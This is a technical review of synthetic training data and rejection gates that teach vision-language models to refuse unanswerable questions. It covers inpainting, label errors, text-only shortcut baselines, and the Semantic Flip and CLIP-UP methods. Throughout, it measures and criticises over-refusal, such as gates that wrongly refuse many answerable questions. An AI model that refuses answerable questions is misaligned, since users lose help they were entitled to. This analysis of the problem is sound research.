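Context can give the answer away even after a perfect removal. If an edit removes a skier's skis, the person is still plainly standing on snow, which hints at what is missing. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests for this effect by erasing one object from each photograph, filling in the background, and checking whether a model still detects the object. For training data, it is hard to decide when a contextual guess is good enough to count as an answer. For example, a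 charging base on the counter suggests that the missing object is an electric kettle, but doesn't indicate its colour.

The filling can introduce its own errors. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) warns that diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, can fill a hole with plausible content that is semantically wrong. If a kettle is removed from a stove, for example, the most plausible filling might be another kettle. *BEAF* uses LaMa because it removed objects better than diffusion models did. But in the comparison pictures in *FuLLaMa* (2026), which presents a newer removal method, LaMa leaves a blur where a large cupcake used to be.

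General image editors can also alter parts of the picture outside the mask. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) raises this concern about Nano Banana 2, a recent editing model. The study's main findings held when it repeated the edits with an older kind of inpainter. That supports its conclusions about how models describe scenes, but a training label can still be wrong if the editor makes an unnoticed change to the detail a question asks about. Models built to remove objects from video may produce steadier results than LaMa does frame by frame, but *Physics-Aware Video Instance Removal Benchmark* (2026) compares four such models to expose a trade-off between stable filling and physical realism.

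Choosing easier objects avoids some of these problems. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes an object only if it covers between 1.5% and 20% of the image, barely overlaps other objects and is not close to the border. In a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, the smallest permitted object would have about the area of a square 68 pixels wide. The method also excludes images with more than ten annotated objects. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) instructs a language model to choose the object and to avoid walls, roads, large tables and other things that hold a scene together. Both sets of rules should give cleaner edits, but they also favour uncluttered pictures and medium-sized objects. Training data made this way would contain few edits of small, partly hidden objects, such as a kettle behind a pan.

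### Impossible scenes

Image generators can also make a scene from scratch. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 pictures of things that do not exist, with five questions about each. AI tools generated the pictures of surreal scenes and of animals fused with objects, while the pictures of fictional or mythological figures come from public websites. One generated picture shows a robotic horse, and one question about it is what it consumes to keep its machinery running.

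These pictures are for testing, not training. Saadat and colleagues told the models they could mark a question as uncertain. GPT-4o did so for 93.0% of the questions about fused animals and objects, but this fell to 73.8% when the prompt listed four wrong answers to choose from. LLaVA, a small open model, refused over 95% of the questions in every category without options. It also refused 97.2% of ordinary VQA v2 questions, so its high refusal rate is not evidence that it can recognise an impossible scene.

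Another photograph could show the colour of a missing kettle, but none could show what a robotic horse eats, because the animal is invented. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. "How does Zeus generate electricity?" has no scientific answer, but a user might reasonably want the one from mythology.

### How near each change comes to the original

The changes differ in how much of the original pair they keep, and therefore in what a model can use to tell that the kettle question has lost its answer:

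| Change | What stays the same | What a model can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Erase and fill | Almost the whole picture | No kettle anywhere, or signs of editing |
| Black mask or copied patch | Everything outside the object | An obvious patch where the kettle was |
| Similar picture | The general kind of scene | No kettle, or a scene that suits the question less well |
| Impossible scene | Nothing, since there is no original | A thing that could not exist |

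Erasing an object and filling the gap gives the nearest miss. If a kettle is erased from a kitchen, the stove, sink and cupboard still make a kettle likely, so the general look of the room does not help a model to refuse. If the edit is clean, the model has to check whether the picture contains a kettle. A similar kitchen without a kettle requires the same check. A dining room is easier, because a model could learn to refuse questions about kettles in dining rooms without looking for the kettle, and blank or unrelated pictures are easier still.

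Saadat and colleagues suggest that models notice relatively easily when a question concerns an absent object, such as the colour of an apple in a picture without one. That may be true when nothing else in the picture suggests an apple. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that VLMs often report an essential part of something as visible after an edit has removed it. Its image set is small and is meant to show that the problem exists, not to rank models. Still, the results suggest that careful removals are hard for models because the rest of the image implies that the missing part is there.

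Replacing the picture has a clear advantage over erasing an object from it, because the original and the replacement are both real photographs. Erasing a kettle may leave a smudge, and a model could then learn to refuse smudged pictures without checking for a kettle.

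## Checking the labels and removing shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the "refuse" label without any comparison of question and image, such as the smudge left where a kettle was edited out of a picture. A model that relies on smudges will do well on similar edited pictures and fail on real photographs. Wrong labels do more direct harm, because they teach the model to refuse questions it should answer. For example, a rewriter might produce "What colour is the kettle in the sink?" for a picture where the kettle is in the sink, and the pair would then be wrongly labelled "refuse".

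### When wrong labels cause over-refusal

Wrong labels do little damage if they are spread thinly. Consider a classifier that learns from cross-entropy when to refuse, with equal total weight on the two labels. Some kind of question-image pair makes up a share a of the answerable examples. Because of labelling mistakes, pairs of the same kind also make up a share e of the refusal examples. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, its loss is lowest when it gives all of them the refusal probability

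p = e ÷ (e + a)

With a threshold of 0.5, it refuses them if e is larger than a.

Suppose 8% of the refusal examples are actually answerable and are a random mix of ordinary questions. Then a is 1, e is 0.08 and p is about 7%, so the classifier still answers. Now suppose the mistakes are concentrated in questions that correctly state an object's location. These questions make up 2% of the answerable examples but 6% of the refusal examples, because the rewriter often inserted a location that happened to be true. Then p is 75%, and the classifier refuses these questions even when the picture shows the answer.

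Label errors are likely to cluster, because a generator tends to repeat its mistakes. In the fine variant of Q-FLIP, false premises are the most likely source of errors. If the three strategies supplied equal numbers of questions and all the errors were in false-premise questions, an overall error rate of 8% would mean that 24% of the false-premise questions were mislabeled.

### What human checks found

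About half of the noun swaps in *UNK-VQA* left the question answerable, so a program that labelled every swap "refuse" without a check would have been wrong about half the time.

Guo and colleagues took a majority vote among at least three workers on whether each question was answerable. Workers who called it answerable were also asked to choose among the original answer, a model's answer and a random one. All workers rated their confidence from 1 to 5, most often choosing 4.

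If each of three workers were wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Keeping only unanimous pairs would cut the error to about 0.1% but discard 27% of the examples. Real mistakes are not independent, because a confusing question tends to mislead all three workers, so both error rates are too low.

In Chandu and colleagues' study, one author checked 6,000 test examples built from VQA v2 pictures and rejected about 1,200. The finished test set has roughly 2,300 unanswerable and 2,500 answerable examples of this type. If the original 6,000 were split equally between the two, the check removed about 700 of the 3,000 examples labeled unanswerable (23%) and about 500 of the 3,000 labeled answerable.

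The unchecked training set includes about 12,000 edited VQA v2 pictures made by the same process. At the same error rate, about 2,800 of them would train the model to refuse an answerable question. The set also includes edited GQA pictures, whose error rate could differ because a program chose the objects from scene graphs.

The Q-FLIP spot check in *Semantic Flip* had a pass rate of just over 92%, which implies that up to 8% of the 3,303 training questions, or about 264, could have the wrong label. But the check covered only about 5% of the questions, or roughly 165, and 13 failures in a sample of that size are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 13%, or roughly 160 to 430 questions. The reviewer was also looking for obvious failures, so the count may miss questions that can be answered only by watching the video carefully.

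Test labels need checking too, because a wrong one can make a correct answer look like an error. *Semantic Flip* gives two accounts of how the 135 unanswerable questions in its test set about campus videos were checked. According to the main text, three robotics specialists compared every question with the video and kept only those on which they all agreed. According to the appendix, one author checked the questions using automatic captions and a sample of the frames. The second procedure could miss an object, such as a printer, that was not in the sampled frames or the captions.

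Wu and colleagues used a better test of answerability in their survey of questions for robots. Two annotators independently tried to answer each question from the video. If both concluded that they could not, the question counted as unanswerable. If they gave conflicting answers, a senior annotator decided whether the video lacked the information or one of them had made a mistake. Trying to answer a question takes more work than just labelling it, but an annotator who has to name a kettle's colour is unlikely to overlook a visible kettle. The procedure leans towards refusal because unresolved disputes also counted as unanswerable.

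### Labels that the wording gives away

Even when a rewritten question is labelled correctly, its text can reveal the label. The answerable questions usually come from an existing dataset, while a language model or a new group of annotators writes the unanswerable ones. The two groups may differ in length, subject or word choice. If each rewritten question also appears only with the label "refuse", a model can learn to recognise these questions by their text and ignore the picture.

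Wu and colleagues tested for this after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, on their robot questions. Fine-tuning raised its F1 for refusals from 40.0% to 86.1%, which looks like a great success. They then replaced the images with random ones or removed them, and also trained two much simpler classifiers on the questions alone:

| System | Input | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned VLM | Question and video frames | 86.1% | 86.5% |
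| Fine-tuned VLM | Question and random images | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuned VLM | Question only | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| BERT, a small language model | Question only | 85.1% | 84.9% |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | Question only | 85.8% | 85.9% |

The classifier in the last row does little more than count words. TF-IDF gives each word in a question a value that rises with how often it occurs there and falls with how common it is across all the questions. Logistic regression multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of refusal. The classifier uses no visual information, yet its F1 was within half a percentage point of the fine-tuned VLM's.

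Words such as "who" and "design" were strong cues that a question was unanswerable. "Who put the vase on the table?" is usually unanswerable from a video of an empty room, so a system that refuses "who" questions will often be right, but it will also refuse when the video shows somebody putting down the vase. Wu and colleagues give examples in which their fine-tuned models responded identically to the same question about different scenes.

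Some of this accuracy is legitimate. Anyone can tell from the words alone that "Is the painting beautiful?" is a matter of taste, or that a question requires opening a box or asks for something that video rarely records. These are three of the five types in the dataset, which are about equally common. A text-only classifier that recognised all three perfectly, refused no answerable question, and missed every false premise and ambiguous reference would have 60% recall, 100% specificity and 80% accuracy. The word counter reached 85.9%, so it seems to have also detected some false premises and ambiguous references from their wording. The comparison is rough, because a vague phrase such as "the object" is a legitimate clue to ambiguity.

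Having the same language model paraphrase both groups of questions, so that they share a style, isn't enough, because paraphrasing may hide who wrote a question but keeps its subject and leaves a "who" question as a "who" question. Wu and colleagues had already paraphrased the answerable and unanswerable questions alike, five times each, when they built the dataset.

*Semantic Flip* cites the finding about the word counter but reports no question-only classifier. It needs one because a question in the fine variant must match a text pattern for its strategy, so the filter favours recognisable wording. The V-FLIP video edits help because they pair the same question with both labels, but there were at most 198 of them. If wording revealed every Q-FLIP question, a question-only classifier could correctly label 3,303 of the 3,501 refusal examples (94%) without mislabelling any answerable ones.

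*Semantic Flip* offers reasons to doubt that its rejection gate, a small classifier added to a frozen VLM, depends on wording. It argues that freezing the VLM reduces the risk of learning text-only shortcuts. This may be true, since the gate has far fewer trainable parameters than the VLM, but the features it receives still describe the question. The paper also reports that the gate refuses types of question absent from its training examples, so the gate can't simply have memorised words typical of the types it was trained on.

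That evidence rules out the narrowest kind of wording cue, but not a broader one. The answerable questions for both training and testing come from the same benchmark, so the gate could have learned to refuse any question that isn't worded like them. It would then also refuse new types of unanswerable question. Training a classifier that uses only word counts on the Q-FLIP examples, and testing it on the same questions as the gate, would show how much of the gate's performance this cue could explain. The test would take minutes to run.

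A more thorough remedy is to find another image that answers the rewritten question. For example, "What colour is the kettle in the sink?" can be paired with the original kitchen as a refusal example and with a photograph of a kettle in a sink as an answerable one. The wording then can't predict the label, but someone has to find or make the second image.

Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, studied a dataset with much weaker shortcuts. They drew 10,000 examples from *UNK-VQA*, with 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable examples for each of the five changes. A classifier therefore can't infer the label from a black patch or a swapped noun alone. They also kept all examples derived from the same original question in the same set (training, validation or test), so that a classifier couldn't recognise a question from training and repeat its label.

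They then tested whether signals from InstructBLIP, an older VLM that they left unchanged, could separate answerable from unanswerable pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random answerable pair above a random unanswerable one. Guessing gives 0.5. A classifier using only InstructBLIP's representation of the question scored 0.511. This suggests that the wording reveals very little about whether a question is answerable, although a classifier based on word counts might still detect a cue that is hidden in this representation.

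The methods that used the image hardly did better. The best of them, the similarity that CLIP computes between image and question, scored 0.543. A small neural network scored 0.772 on its training examples but only 0.515 on new ones, so any check for shortcuts has to use held-out questions.

An accuracy of 86% was possible on a dataset where words reveal the label, while almost nothing worked on *UNK-VQA*, where they do not. This contrast does not measure the size of the shortcut, because the datasets and models differ and noisy crowd labels could also lower the *UNK-VQA* scores. A newer VLM, or one trained to refuse, might do much better on *UNK-VQA*. Still, the contrast is a reason to distrust a high refusal score until someone has run the text-only baseline.

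### Labels that editing traces give away

Editing the image instead of the question avoids the wording problem but creates a similar one in the pixels. If every edited picture is labelled "refuse" and every untouched picture "answer", a model can learn to detect the edit. The right control is to erase an object that the question does not depend on and keep the label "answer". For example, the answer to "What colour is the kettle?" is still "red" after the fruit bowl is erased from the kitchen photograph. A model that answers this question for the original picture but refuses it for the edited one has reacted to the edit.

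The control is fair only if the two edits are alike. The irrelevant object should be about as large as the relevant one, and the same inpainter should fill both holes. The question must also still be answerable without the irrelevant object. For example, erasing the stove under the kettle would make "What is the kettle standing on?" unanswerable.

Chandu and colleagues tried this control while building their dataset. They erased randomly chosen objects from pictures whose questions stayed answerable, and left these examples out after finding that performance did not change significantly, though they do not give the figures. The result is mildly reassuring, but it depends heavily on the test. In the edited-picture part of their finished test set, the unanswerable examples have edited pictures and the answerable ones have clean pictures, so a model can still do well by looking for traces of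 editing. A stronger control would also put irrelevant edits into the test set and count how many more answerable questions the model refuses.

An edited picture can also serve as its own control. After an edit removes the kettle, the model should refuse to answer "What colour is the kettle?", but "What colour is the stove?" is still answerable. Training on both questions pairs the smudge left by the edit with both labels, refusal and answer. This requires no further editing, only a second question about something the edit didn't change.

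*Semantic Flip* approaches the matter indirectly, by comparing LaMa with four cruder ways of filling the hole. A gate trained with each kind of fill, alongside the same Q-FLIP questions, gave these results on 190 answerable and 190 unanswerable robot questions:

| Fill for the erased region | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMa inpainting | 0.738 | 0.679 | 0.905 | 0.453 |
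| Average colour of the picture | 0.714 | 0.668 | 0.826 | 0.511 |
| Mid-grey | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.779 | 0.532 |
| Surrounding colour, over a wider mask | 0.692 | 0.658 | 0.768 | 0.547 |
| Random noise | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| No edited videos at all | 0.703 | 0.684 | 0.747 | 0.621 |

The LaMa gate had the best F1 but almost the same balanced accuracy as the noise gate. It correctly refused 44 more unanswerable questions than the noise gate, but also wrongly refused 42 more answerable ones. The gate trained without edited videos had a higher balanced accuracy than all five. With only 380 questions, the gaps in balanced accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

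Using a threshold of 0.5 for every gate puts LaMa at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. When *Semantic Flip* raised the LaMa gate's threshold to 0.6, specificity rose to 0.668, about the same as for noise, and recall was still 0.842, compared with 0.674 for noise. LaMa may well be the better fill, even though balanced accuracy at the default threshold hardly shows it.

*Semantic Flip* argues that because the crude fills remain competitive, the gate must be learning that the object is missing rather than learning to spot inpainting. This doesn't follow, because a block of noise is even easier to learn to spot than a LaMa smudge. The test videos contain no fills, so a gate that had learned to refuse whenever it saw noise could not use that rule on them. It would have to rely on what it had learned from the Q-FLIP questions, and should score about as well as a gate trained without edited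 videos. The gate trained on noise fills had a balanced accuracy of 0.674, against 0.684 for the gate trained without edited videos.

A different experiment in *Semantic Flip* is better evidence that the gate learns something besides editing traces. For the campus videos, one gate was trained on V-FLIP and answerable examples, without rewritten questions. On unedited test videos, it refused 64% of the unanswerable questions and 19% of the answerable ones. If it had learned only to detect fills, it should have refused both groups at similar rates. It could still have learned to use traces as well, and measuring their effect would require the control with irrelevant edits.

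A model can also depend on the right part of a picture without judging whether the picture answers the question. Kim and colleagues masked the region that a question was about and measured how far InstructBLIP's confidence in its original answer fell. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average fall was 0.143, compared with 0.026 for a random mask of the same size, so the model was using the relevant region and not merely reacting to a patch. But the size of the fall separated answerable from unanswerable questions no better than guessing (AUROC 0.500).

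Part of the failure may come from the masking, since Kim and colleagues obtained a valid mask for only 54.7% of the test examples and left the others unmasked. But the result makes sense even without the masking problem. If a picture shows two kettles, the answer to "What colour is the kettle?" depends entirely on the kettles, yet the question is still ambiguous. A refusal score that drops when the images are shuffled therefore rules out a shortcut based only on wording, but doesn't prove that the model checks whether the question can be answered.

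### Four checks for a synthetic dataset

1. **Question-only classifier.** Train a word counter and a small language model to predict the label from the question. Test them on questions whose originals were not in the training set, and report each type of question separately. For absent objects, false premises and ambiguous references, accuracy well above chance suggests a wording cue.
2. **Image-only classifier.** Do the same with the pictures and no questions. A high score on edited pictures probably means that the classifier is detecting the edits.
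3. **Irrelevant-edit control.** Ask the trained model the same answerable questions about untouched pictures and about pictures that have lost an unrelated object. A higher false-refusal rate on the edited pictures suggests that the model has learned to refuse traces of editing.
4. **Human audit of each generator.** Draw a separate random sample for every generator and every rewriting strategy, and have two people try to answer the questions without knowing the labels. If they find no wrong labels in 150 examples, the true error rate is probably below 2%. One pooled sample could hide a strategy that is wrong a quarter of the time.

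## Training a rejection gate on an unchanged model

The way to use refusal examples that takes the least compute is to keep the VLM unchanged and train a rejection gate to decide when it may answer. *Semantic Flip* trains one on its Q-FLIP questions, its V-FLIP videos and ordinary answerable pairs.

### How the gate works

Suppose someone asks about the colour of the toaster in a video of a kitchen that has none. The system handles the question in four steps:

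1. The question and the video frames go into Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Its 7 billion or so parameters are frozen, meaning that training never changes them.
2. Each layer of the VLM turns every token of the input into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The gate takes the hidden state of the last token, which the VLM computes just before it starts to write and which can draw on the whole question and video.
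3. A neural network with three layers converts that hidden state into a refusal score p between 0 and 1.
4. If p is above 0.5, the system replies "I cannot answer this question". Otherwise the VLM answers as usual.

Only the small network in step 3 learns anything. Its loss is a class-weighted cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ w_y × [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the training examples. The label y is 1 for a pair the gate should refuse and 0 for an answerable pair, so only one of the two terms counts for each example. The weight w_y is inversely proportional to the number of examples with label y.

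The weights matter because synthetic examples are easy to generate and soon outnumber the answerable ones. The largest training set in the navigation experiment described below had 135 answerable pairs and 1,483 pairs to refuse. Without weights, a gate that refused everything would be right on 92% of that set. The weights make each answerable pair count 11 times as much as a pair to refuse, so the two labels have equal influence overall. This treats false refusals and failures to refuse as equally serious. A developer who cared more about false refusals could give the answerable pairs even more weight.

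Because the VLM is frozen, it answers any question the gate lets through exactly as it would without a gate. But the gate can also block questions the VLM would have answered correctly. If a VLM answers 70 of 100 answerable questions correctly, and the gate blocks half of the 100 regardless of whether the VLM would get them right, the user gets about 35 correct answers. *Semantic Flip* measures how often the system refuses, but not how many questions it still answers correctly.

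### Whether the hidden state contains the answer

A gate like this can work only if the frozen VLM's hidden state differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. He and Chen found a clear difference in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model from the same family. They averaged the hidden states of answerable and unanswerable training questions separately and drew a line between the two averages. They then scored each new question by where its hidden state fell along this line.

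He and Chen drew the line while the model was judging whether questions were answerable, then applied it while the model was answering them. At layer 31, the scores ranked answerable above unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.900, almost as high as the 0.920 during judging. So layer 31 carried information about answerability even when the model wasn't asked to judge it. The result is more convincing because they had already removed questions whose wording gave away the label.

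Kim and colleagues found almost no signal in InstructBLIP that a question was unanswerable. A classifier trained on its Q-Former, the component that compresses the image for the language model, had an AUROC of 0.521 on *UNK-VQA* (chance is 0.5). Adding the question's representation, the model's confidence and the output of an object detector raised this only to 0.530. A small neural network did no better than the linear classifiers, so a more complex gate on the same features probably wouldn't help.

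The two findings can both be right. The models and datasets differ, and Kim and colleagues did not test the hidden states inside the language model, which combines the image and question most fully. Still, anyone adding a gate to a different VLM should first check that its hidden states separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

### The gate against a prompt

The obvious alternative to a gate is to tell the VLM in the prompt that it may refuse. *Semantic Flip* compares the two on 190 answerable and 190 unanswerable questions about videos of houses, taken from AbstainEQA, Wu and colleagues' benchmark of robot questions. Its "coarse" prompt gives a general instruction about refusing, and its "fine" prompt describes the types of question to refuse.

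| System | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Unanswerable questions missed | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on the 7B model | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.816 | 0.521 | 35 | 91 |
| 7B model, fine prompt | 0.694 | 0.584 | 0.942 | 0.226 | 11 | 147 |
| 32B model, coarse prompt | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.895 | 0.242 | 20 | 144 |
| 32B model, fine prompt | 0.674 | 0.540 | 0.953 | 0.126 | 9 | 166 |
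| 32B model, fine prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 0.310 | 0.565 | 0.196 | 0.934 | about 153 | about 12 |
| Refusing everything | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0 | 190 |

The gate refused 155 of the 190 unanswerable questions. It also refused nearly half of the answerable questions (91), so 37% of its refusals were wrong.

The prompts did worse than the gate. With the 32B model, the best prompt scored less than one point higher in F1 than refusing every question. In balanced accuracy, the gate scored about 8 points higher than the best prompt.

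*Semantic Flip* calls the 32B model with the coarse prompt the strongest baseline and reports that the gate beats it by 3.6 points in F1. But in the paper's appendix, the 7B model with the fine prompt scores 0.694, which cuts the gate's lead to 1.7 points. The larger model's size therefore gave no advantage.

The prompting baselines may be weaker than they need to be. When Wu and colleagues gave the same 7B model their coarse prompt on the full benchmark, it had a recall of 75.9% and a precision of 56.8%. Those figures imply a specificity of about 0.42. The version of that prompt in *Semantic Flip* had a specificity of only 0.126 on the same model. The questions differ, and the wording may too, but a gap this large suggests that small details of a prompt matter a great deal. (The figures for the 7B coarse prompt are also identical to those for the 32B fine prompt on all four measures, which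 may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

Wu and colleagues' fine prompt did slightly better, with an implied balanced accuracy of about 0.60. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, the gate would still be roughly 6 points ahead.

Asking the model to reason step by step lowered recall from 0.953 to 0.196 and raised specificity from 0.126 to 0.934, so it went from refusing most questions to answering most of them. *Semantic Flip* suggests that reasoning leads the model to justify a plausible answer instead of rejecting it. That may explain the shift, but balanced accuracy barely changed, which means the model was about as able to tell answerable from unanswerable questions as before.

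Wu and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. The "thinking" variant of Qwen3-VL-32B, which reasons before it answers, refused 21.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 31.3% for the ordinary variant. The thinking variant's refusals were right slightly more often.

The gate's results vary between runs because the Q-FLIP rewriter samples its words at random, so each run produces different training questions. In a rerun reported in the appendix, the gate had an F1 of 0.738, caught 172 unanswerable questions and refused 104 answerable ones. Its F1 was almost 3 points higher than in the original run, but it made 13 more false refusals. A gate on the 32B model had an even higher F1, 0.745, but it refused 118 answerable questions, and its balanced accuracy was slightly below that of the 7B gate in the rerun.

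### How the mix of examples changes the gate

The same trade appears when the training mix changes. *Semantic Flip* kept 3,303 Q-FLIP questions in every run and varied the number of V-FLIP videos:

| V-FLIP videos | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.703 | 0.684 | 142 | 72 |
| 49 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 151 | 78 |
| 99 | 0.739 | 0.679 | 173 | 105 |
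| 148 | 0.744 | 0.708 | 161 | 82 |
| 198 | 0.738 | 0.679 | 172 | 104 |

Using all 198 videos instead of none raised F1 by 3.5 points. The gate caught 30 more unanswerable questions but also refused 32 more answerable ones.

The 198 V-FLIP videos probably had such an effect, despite the 3,303 rewritten questions, because they showed the gate that ordinary-sounding questions can be unanswerable. With Q-FLIP alone, the gate can learn that such questions are safe to answer. Once V-FLIP is added, if the gate can't tell whether the kettle is missing, it has to assign a higher refusal score to every question that sounds like the V-FLIP ones, including answerable ones. Checking the answerable questions that the gate newly refused would show whether this happened.

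The results are also noisy. The gate trained with 148 videos refused fewer answerable questions than those trained with 99 or 198, for no obvious reason. According to the paper's main text, a gate without V-FLIP comes within "a fraction of a point" of the best F1, but the appendix puts the gap at about four points, which matches the figures. Neither passage mentions the false refusals.

The choice of Q-FLIP variant matters at least as much. These are the results for gates trained on the coarse and the fine rewrites:

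| Rewrites | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.746 | 0.718 | 0.826 | 0.611 | 74 |
| Fine | 0.738 | 0.679 | 0.905 | 0.453 | 104 |

The coarse gate missed 15 more unanswerable questions but refused 30 fewer answerable ones. *Semantic Flip* defends the fine variant as its default by pointing out that the difference in F1 is smaller than the variation between training runs, which is 0.013. But it doesn't report this variation for specificity, where the difference is 0.158. Someone who wants to limit over-refusal should probably start with the coarse rewrites.

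Part of this difference may come from where each gate's scores fall relative to the 0.5 threshold, since raising the threshold would also reduce false refusals. But the threshold can't explain all of it, because at 0.5 the coarse gate has higher balanced accuracy than the fine gate and its F1 is no lower. Comparing the two gates at equal recall would settle the question.

### A robot-navigation test

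False answers are more serious when a robot acts on them. Meta-Memory, a navigation agent, searches recorded video for a place that matches a request and outputs map coordinates. It does this even when the requested object was never there, so the robot may set off for an arbitrary spot.

To test refusal in this setting, *Semantic Flip* introduces SpaceReject, which has 135 answerable questions about places on a campus and 135 unanswerable ones. Of the unanswerable questions, 68 ask about absent objects, such as a printer in a seminar room that has none, and 67 ask about properties that a colour camera can't record, such as the temperature of a laboratory. The gate's training videos show a corridor, a laboratory and a cafeteria, while the test videos show a lobby, an outdoor walkway and a street.

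A robot's recording is too long to fit into the VLM whole, so the system retrieves the five stored images and captions that best match the question and passes them to the frozen VLM with the question. As before, the gate scores the VLM's last hidden state and refuses if the score is above 0.5.

| System | Ratio of answerable, Q-FLIP and V-FLIP examples | F1 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
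| Best prompt | none | 0.887 | 0.963 | 0.793 |
| Gate, V-FLIP only | 1:0:1 | 0.687 | 0.639 | 0.809 |
| Gate, Q-FLIP only | 1:1:0 | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.985 |
| Gate, Q-FLIP only | 1:10:0 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| Gate, both | 1:1:1 | 0.902 | 0.950 | 0.833 |
| Gate, both | 1:10:1 | 0.956 | 0.947 | 0.966 |

The best gate missed about 7 unanswerable questions and refused about 5 answerable ones. In AbstainEQA, by contrast, the same kind of gate refused 91 of 190.

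When the three kinds of example were equally common, adding V-FLIP to Q-FLIP raised recall from 0.895 to 0.950 but lowered specificity from 0.985 to 0.833, which means about 20 more false refusals. With ten times as many Q-FLIP questions, adding V-FLIP no longer lowered specificity, but it raised recall by the equivalent of only one to two more correct refusals.

The prompts did best when the agent could choose refusal as a tool during its search. A check before the search had a specificity of 0.556, and a check on the final coordinates had 0.393. Both figures, like the best prompt's, are for an agent built on Qwen3-8B. The check on the final coordinates refused 82 of the 135 answerable questions, although *Semantic Flip* says it tends to refuse too little.

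Adding retrieved images to these text-only checks did not reliably help. F1 rose from 0.749 to 0.825 for the check on the final coordinates, but fell from 0.818 to 0.787 for the check before the search and from 0.887 to 0.825 when refusal was offered as a tool. The gate's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from images alone.

### Why SpaceReject is easier

SpaceReject leaves out most of what makes AbstainEQA hard. It has no subjective questions, ambiguous references or false premises about objects that are present. Half of its unanswerable questions can also be identified from their wording, because they ask for something like a temperature or a smell, while the answerable ones ask for a place. A word-based classifier that refused only those 67 questions would have a recall of 0.50, a specificity of 1.00 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75 without using any video.

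The other half could be open to a subtler shortcut. The answerable questions come from an existing dataset, while Claude drafted the unanswerable ones and another language model wrote the Q-FLIP training questions. A gate could therefore do well, even in a new building, by learning to recognise questions written by a language model. The separate test videos rule out memorised images but not this shortcut. Without a question-only baseline, it is unclear how much of the 0.956 depends on the video.

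The labels are another reason for caution, since the main text and the appendix give different accounts of who checked them and how. Other researchers will need the data to resolve these doubts. The abstract describes the datasets as publicly available, but the *Semantic Flip* project page lists the questions, videos and annotations as "coming soon".

SpaceRejectExtra, a harder version of SpaceReject, has 2,520 unanswerable questions about the same campus, divided equally among the five types in AbstainEQA. *Semantic Flip* describes how the set was made but gives no gate results for it. Those results would help show whether the gate does well on SpaceReject because navigation suits it or because the questions are easy.

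The gate adds little computation in either setting. For questions about house videos, it reuses a computation the VLM performs anyway. For navigation, it takes an extra 3.4 seconds per question on a single graphics card, compared with about 17 seconds for the agent's search. *Semantic Flip* estimates that the whole system would run 1.4 times as fast, because the agent doesn't search after a refusal. The estimate assumes a perfect gate and a test in which half of the questions are unanswerable. If every question were answerable, the gate would make the system about 20% slower.

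### Learning from image-question similarity

A frozen VLM's hidden state is not the only possible source of a refusal signal. Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025), in *CLIP-UP*, measure how well the question matches the picture and pass the result to the VLM, which then decides for itself. *CLIP-UP* appeared at WACV 2026, a computer-vision conference. For an open question, the method works as follows:

1. Structure-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained to distinguish sentences with similar wording and different meanings, turns the image into a list of 768 numbers, v. It turns the question into another list of the same length, q.
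2. A program multiplies the two lists entry by entry to give a correlation vector, u = v ⊙ q. The sum of its entries is the usual CLIP similarity score, but the vector also keeps the 768 separate products.
3. A single trained layer converts u into a vector e of the size that the language model takes as input.
4. The frozen VLM receives e alongside the image and question, and writes either an answer or "I cannot answer".

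For multiple-choice questions, the program pairs the question with each option and joins up to four correlation vectors. The picture should match one of these pairs well if the correct answer is among the options.

Training adjusts only the layer in step 3, using cross-entropy on the text the VLM should write. This takes about 20 minutes for a 7B model. Freezing the VLM protects its existing answers less here than it does with a separate gate, because the vector e is part of the VLM's input and can change the answer to "What colour is the kettle?" even when the VLM doesn't refuse. A simple text rule leaves the vector out when the input is not a question, such as a request for a caption, so only those inputs are sure to get the same response as before.

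A second version also changes the model's effective weights. It builds on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds the product of two small trained matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix. Vardi and colleagues insert the correlation vector between them:

ΔW = B × (P′(u) + C) × A

Here ΔW is the change to the weight matrix, P′ is a trained layer that turns u into a small square matrix, and C is a trained matrix that does not depend on the input. The model therefore has slightly different weights for every question. This version gets better results, but it no longer leaves the model unchanged.

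The training sets are small. For multiple-choice questions, *CLIP-UP* uses 699 hand-checked pairs, each with an answerable question and an unanswerable counterpart. The unanswerable questions either lack the correct option or have options or a picture taken from another question. For open questions, it uses 650 pairs from an existing dataset, with the unanswerable questions drawn from a category called "Absurd". Few of these are near-misses, since a picture chosen at random will rarely show a similar scene.

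### What CLIP-UP costs on answerable questions

Vardi and colleagues tested the open-question version on 2,500 pairs from RGQA, the test set introduced in *Toward Unsupervised Realistic Visual Question Answering*. The last column below gives the share of pairs in which the model both answered the answerable question correctly and refused the unanswerable one.

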